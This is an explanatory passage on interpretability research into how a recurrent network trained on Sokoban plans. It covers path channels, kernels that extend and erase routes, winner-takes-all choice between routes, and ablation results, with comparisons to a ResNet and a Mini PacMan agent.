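In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read the plan without probes. Each of the DRC's three layers outputs 32 numbers per square, and the team inspected all 96 of these channels. Twenty represent future box pushes and ten represent future agent moves, with each channel covering one direction. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Another 29 channels combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mostly hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

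Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves from ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel. The plan therefore contains some information about the order of moves, which the probes' simple map of arrows lacked.

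To test whether the network depends on these channels, the team erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. They measured the fall in the share of medium levels solved:

| Channels erased | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

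The last row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing 59 would probably do more damage than erasing 37 whatever they contained. Erasing path channels was still about four times as harmful. This slightly overstates their importance, because some of the other channels hold only the next action, which the network recomputes at every step. Still, it is fairly clear that the network keeps information that has to last in the path channels.

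Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's next move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when editing with a box probe. The team suggests that probes do slightly worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### Extending and erasing routes

The network draws routes with its convolutional filters, also called kernels. Those that read the board start a route by activating a few squares beside each box and target. Other kernels then extend it. Leaving out the LSTM's gates, the change in a "box right" channel during one update looks roughly like this:

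new r(x) = r(x) + a·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1) − stop(x).

Here *r(x)* is the activity at position *x* along a row, and *a* and *b* are positive weights. The *a* term extends a route forwards from a box, one square to the right, and the *b* term extends it backwards from a target. The last term is large at walls and other places where the route should end. Separate kernels let a route turn by passing activity to another direction's channel, but these kernels are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight when possible.

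These kernels amount to part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the state of the world. A box pushed right moves one square, and the kernel's weights encode that shift. So the network learned something about how boxes move, although it was trained only on reward.

The same kernels also erase routes. At a wall, the stopping term can make the activity negative. The kernels then pass the negative value back along the route just as they passed the positive value forward, so the route disappears from its end towards its beginning.

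Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20-by-20 level. A route growing back from the target reached a junction, continued straight, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activity spread back from the wall and weakened the route at the junction. A different branch then took over and eventually joined the route growing from the box. When the team forced the activity near the wall to stay positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

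They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly faded after a neighbouring square turned negative. Keeping that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where other processes also suppress activity. This is evidence that the network performs one kind of evaluation, dropping routes because an obstacle blocks them. It also explains why the maps of Bush and colleagues changed when a wall appeared.

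When two routes are open, high short-term channel activity for one direction suppresses activity for the other directions at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. The team calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were visible at first, but one soon vanished. After the team cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed.

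So the network can hold two candidate routes at once, which the earlier study had failed to find. Separate channels can show both directions at the square where the routes split, which a probe that gives each square only one label can't do. The DRC also differs from dead-end filling, the maze rule that erases blocked paths but leaves both sides of a loop open. It erases blocked routes in a similar way, then uses winner-takes-all to choose between the ones that remain.

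The competition's characteristic pattern of weights was in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps, during the period when most of the thinking-time gain develops. The team also found path channels and extension kernels in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism isn't unique to one network.

The mechanism also explains how stronger connections let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. Without them, activity faded after 10 to 15 squares, so routes from distant boxes and targets never met. The paper's main text gives the strengthening factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.2 was enough, and at 1.4 the activity got stuck in a loop. The same change raised the largest solvable zigzag level from 15 squares across to 25. The network already had a procedure that worked over long distances, but its weights suited small boards.

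### Choosing without measuring length

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't encode a route's length, although one would expect weaker activity for longer routes because each step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually selects short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the first route to connect then suppresses the rest.

The researchers tested the network on a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route, whose activity was stronger when it reached the target. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter route.

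This is an odd way to evaluate plans, but it isn't a strong reason to deny that the network plans. Breadth-first search can also find a shortest route through a maze without comparing lengths, because it explores squares in order of distance and stops when it first reaches the goal. The DRC's race has a similar effect when both routes start from nothing, though its preference for straight lines can distort the result.

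How the mechanism fares depends on the definition of planning:

| Definition | Does the DRC meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto: uses a model to produce or improve a policy | Partly, because its kernels encode where pushes move boxes and where routes must stop |
| Moerland and colleagues: can try actions and go back, and stores a local solution | Largely, because it draws and erases routes without moving, and the routes are for the current level |
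| Guez and colleagues: behaves as a planner should | Yes, because it shows all three signs |
| Bush and colleagues: forms plans, evaluates them and is guided by them | Yes, if rejecting blocked or conflicting routes is enough to count as evaluation |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: has a plan | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: searches | Only in a weak sense, because it picks between routes without scoring their outcomes |

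The DRC closely resembles the repairer, the imaginary agent that marks a route, finds a fault and marks another, except that it can also briefly hold two routes and keep one. It seems fair to call it a planner, but "search program" would wrongly suggest that its circuit compares the results of complete solutions.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They compare the activity in its path channels to a learned value function. The comparison is reasonable for blocked routes, which get negative values, but less convincing for open ones, because a proper value would fall as a route got longer.

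The biggest gap in the account is how the network orders the boxes. The circuit explains how it finds a route for one box, but the team can't yet explain how it decides when to switch to another. They also found that moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason. In the doorway level, both boxes have easy routes, and success depends on which one moves first. The trap-level interventions suggest that the network can detect such a conflict, but nobody has traced the connections responsible, so its choice of order could still depend on a set of learned rules.

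### Networks that gain little or nothing from time

Bush and colleagues also applied their method to DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1). DRC(1,9) had hardly benefited from thinking steps, so a tester who relied on the thinking-time gain would have had almost no reason to suspect that it planned. Yet probes could read both labels from its memory, its map became more accurate over 45 extra ticks, and edits to the map steered it onto longer routes.

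In DRC(9,1), the map was clear only in the upper layers, with box arrows in layers 6 to 8 and agent arrows in layers 8 and 9. The network may therefore work out where the boxes should go before it works out how the agent should move. Editing the box arrows worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8, so a layer can evidently contain an accurate copy of a plan without being where the network changes it.

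The thinking-time test doesn't work on the ResNet because it has no memory, but the ResNet could still plan by using successive layers as its rounds of computation. Reading the map after every layer of such a network is equivalent to reading it after every tick of a network with memory.

Bush and colleagues did this with a 24-block ResNet. The box arrows became more accurate up to about the tenth block and the agent arrows up to about the sixteenth, and each became less accurate after its peak. In four example levels, the map grew and changed from block to block much as the DRC's does from tick to tick, and in two of them it had reached a working solution by the tenth block. This may help explain why a ResNet and a DRC that were equally good at ordinary levels were also about equally good at harder ones. Perhaps both networks plan, the DRC by repeating its layers and the ResNet by having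 more of them.

The interventions on the ResNet are harder to interpret. They worked very well in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks, and the team had to make the edits four times as strong. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan in the first block and refines it afterwards. But a strong edit so early might also act like a change to the board, such as a wall across the short route, and the later blocks would then respond to it as usual. The team calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than their evidence for the DRC.

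They also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes could barely read the agent label used in Sokoban from this network's memory. After some experimenting, they found that probes did better at predicting which squares the agent would step off within the next sixteen moves. The decoded paths often led to a power pill, which lets the agent eat ghosts, or to a ghost it could already eat. A shorter horizon makes sense because the ghosts keep moving, but trying several labels also makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. The team ran no interventions in this game, so these paths might guide the agent or only reflect where it usually goes.
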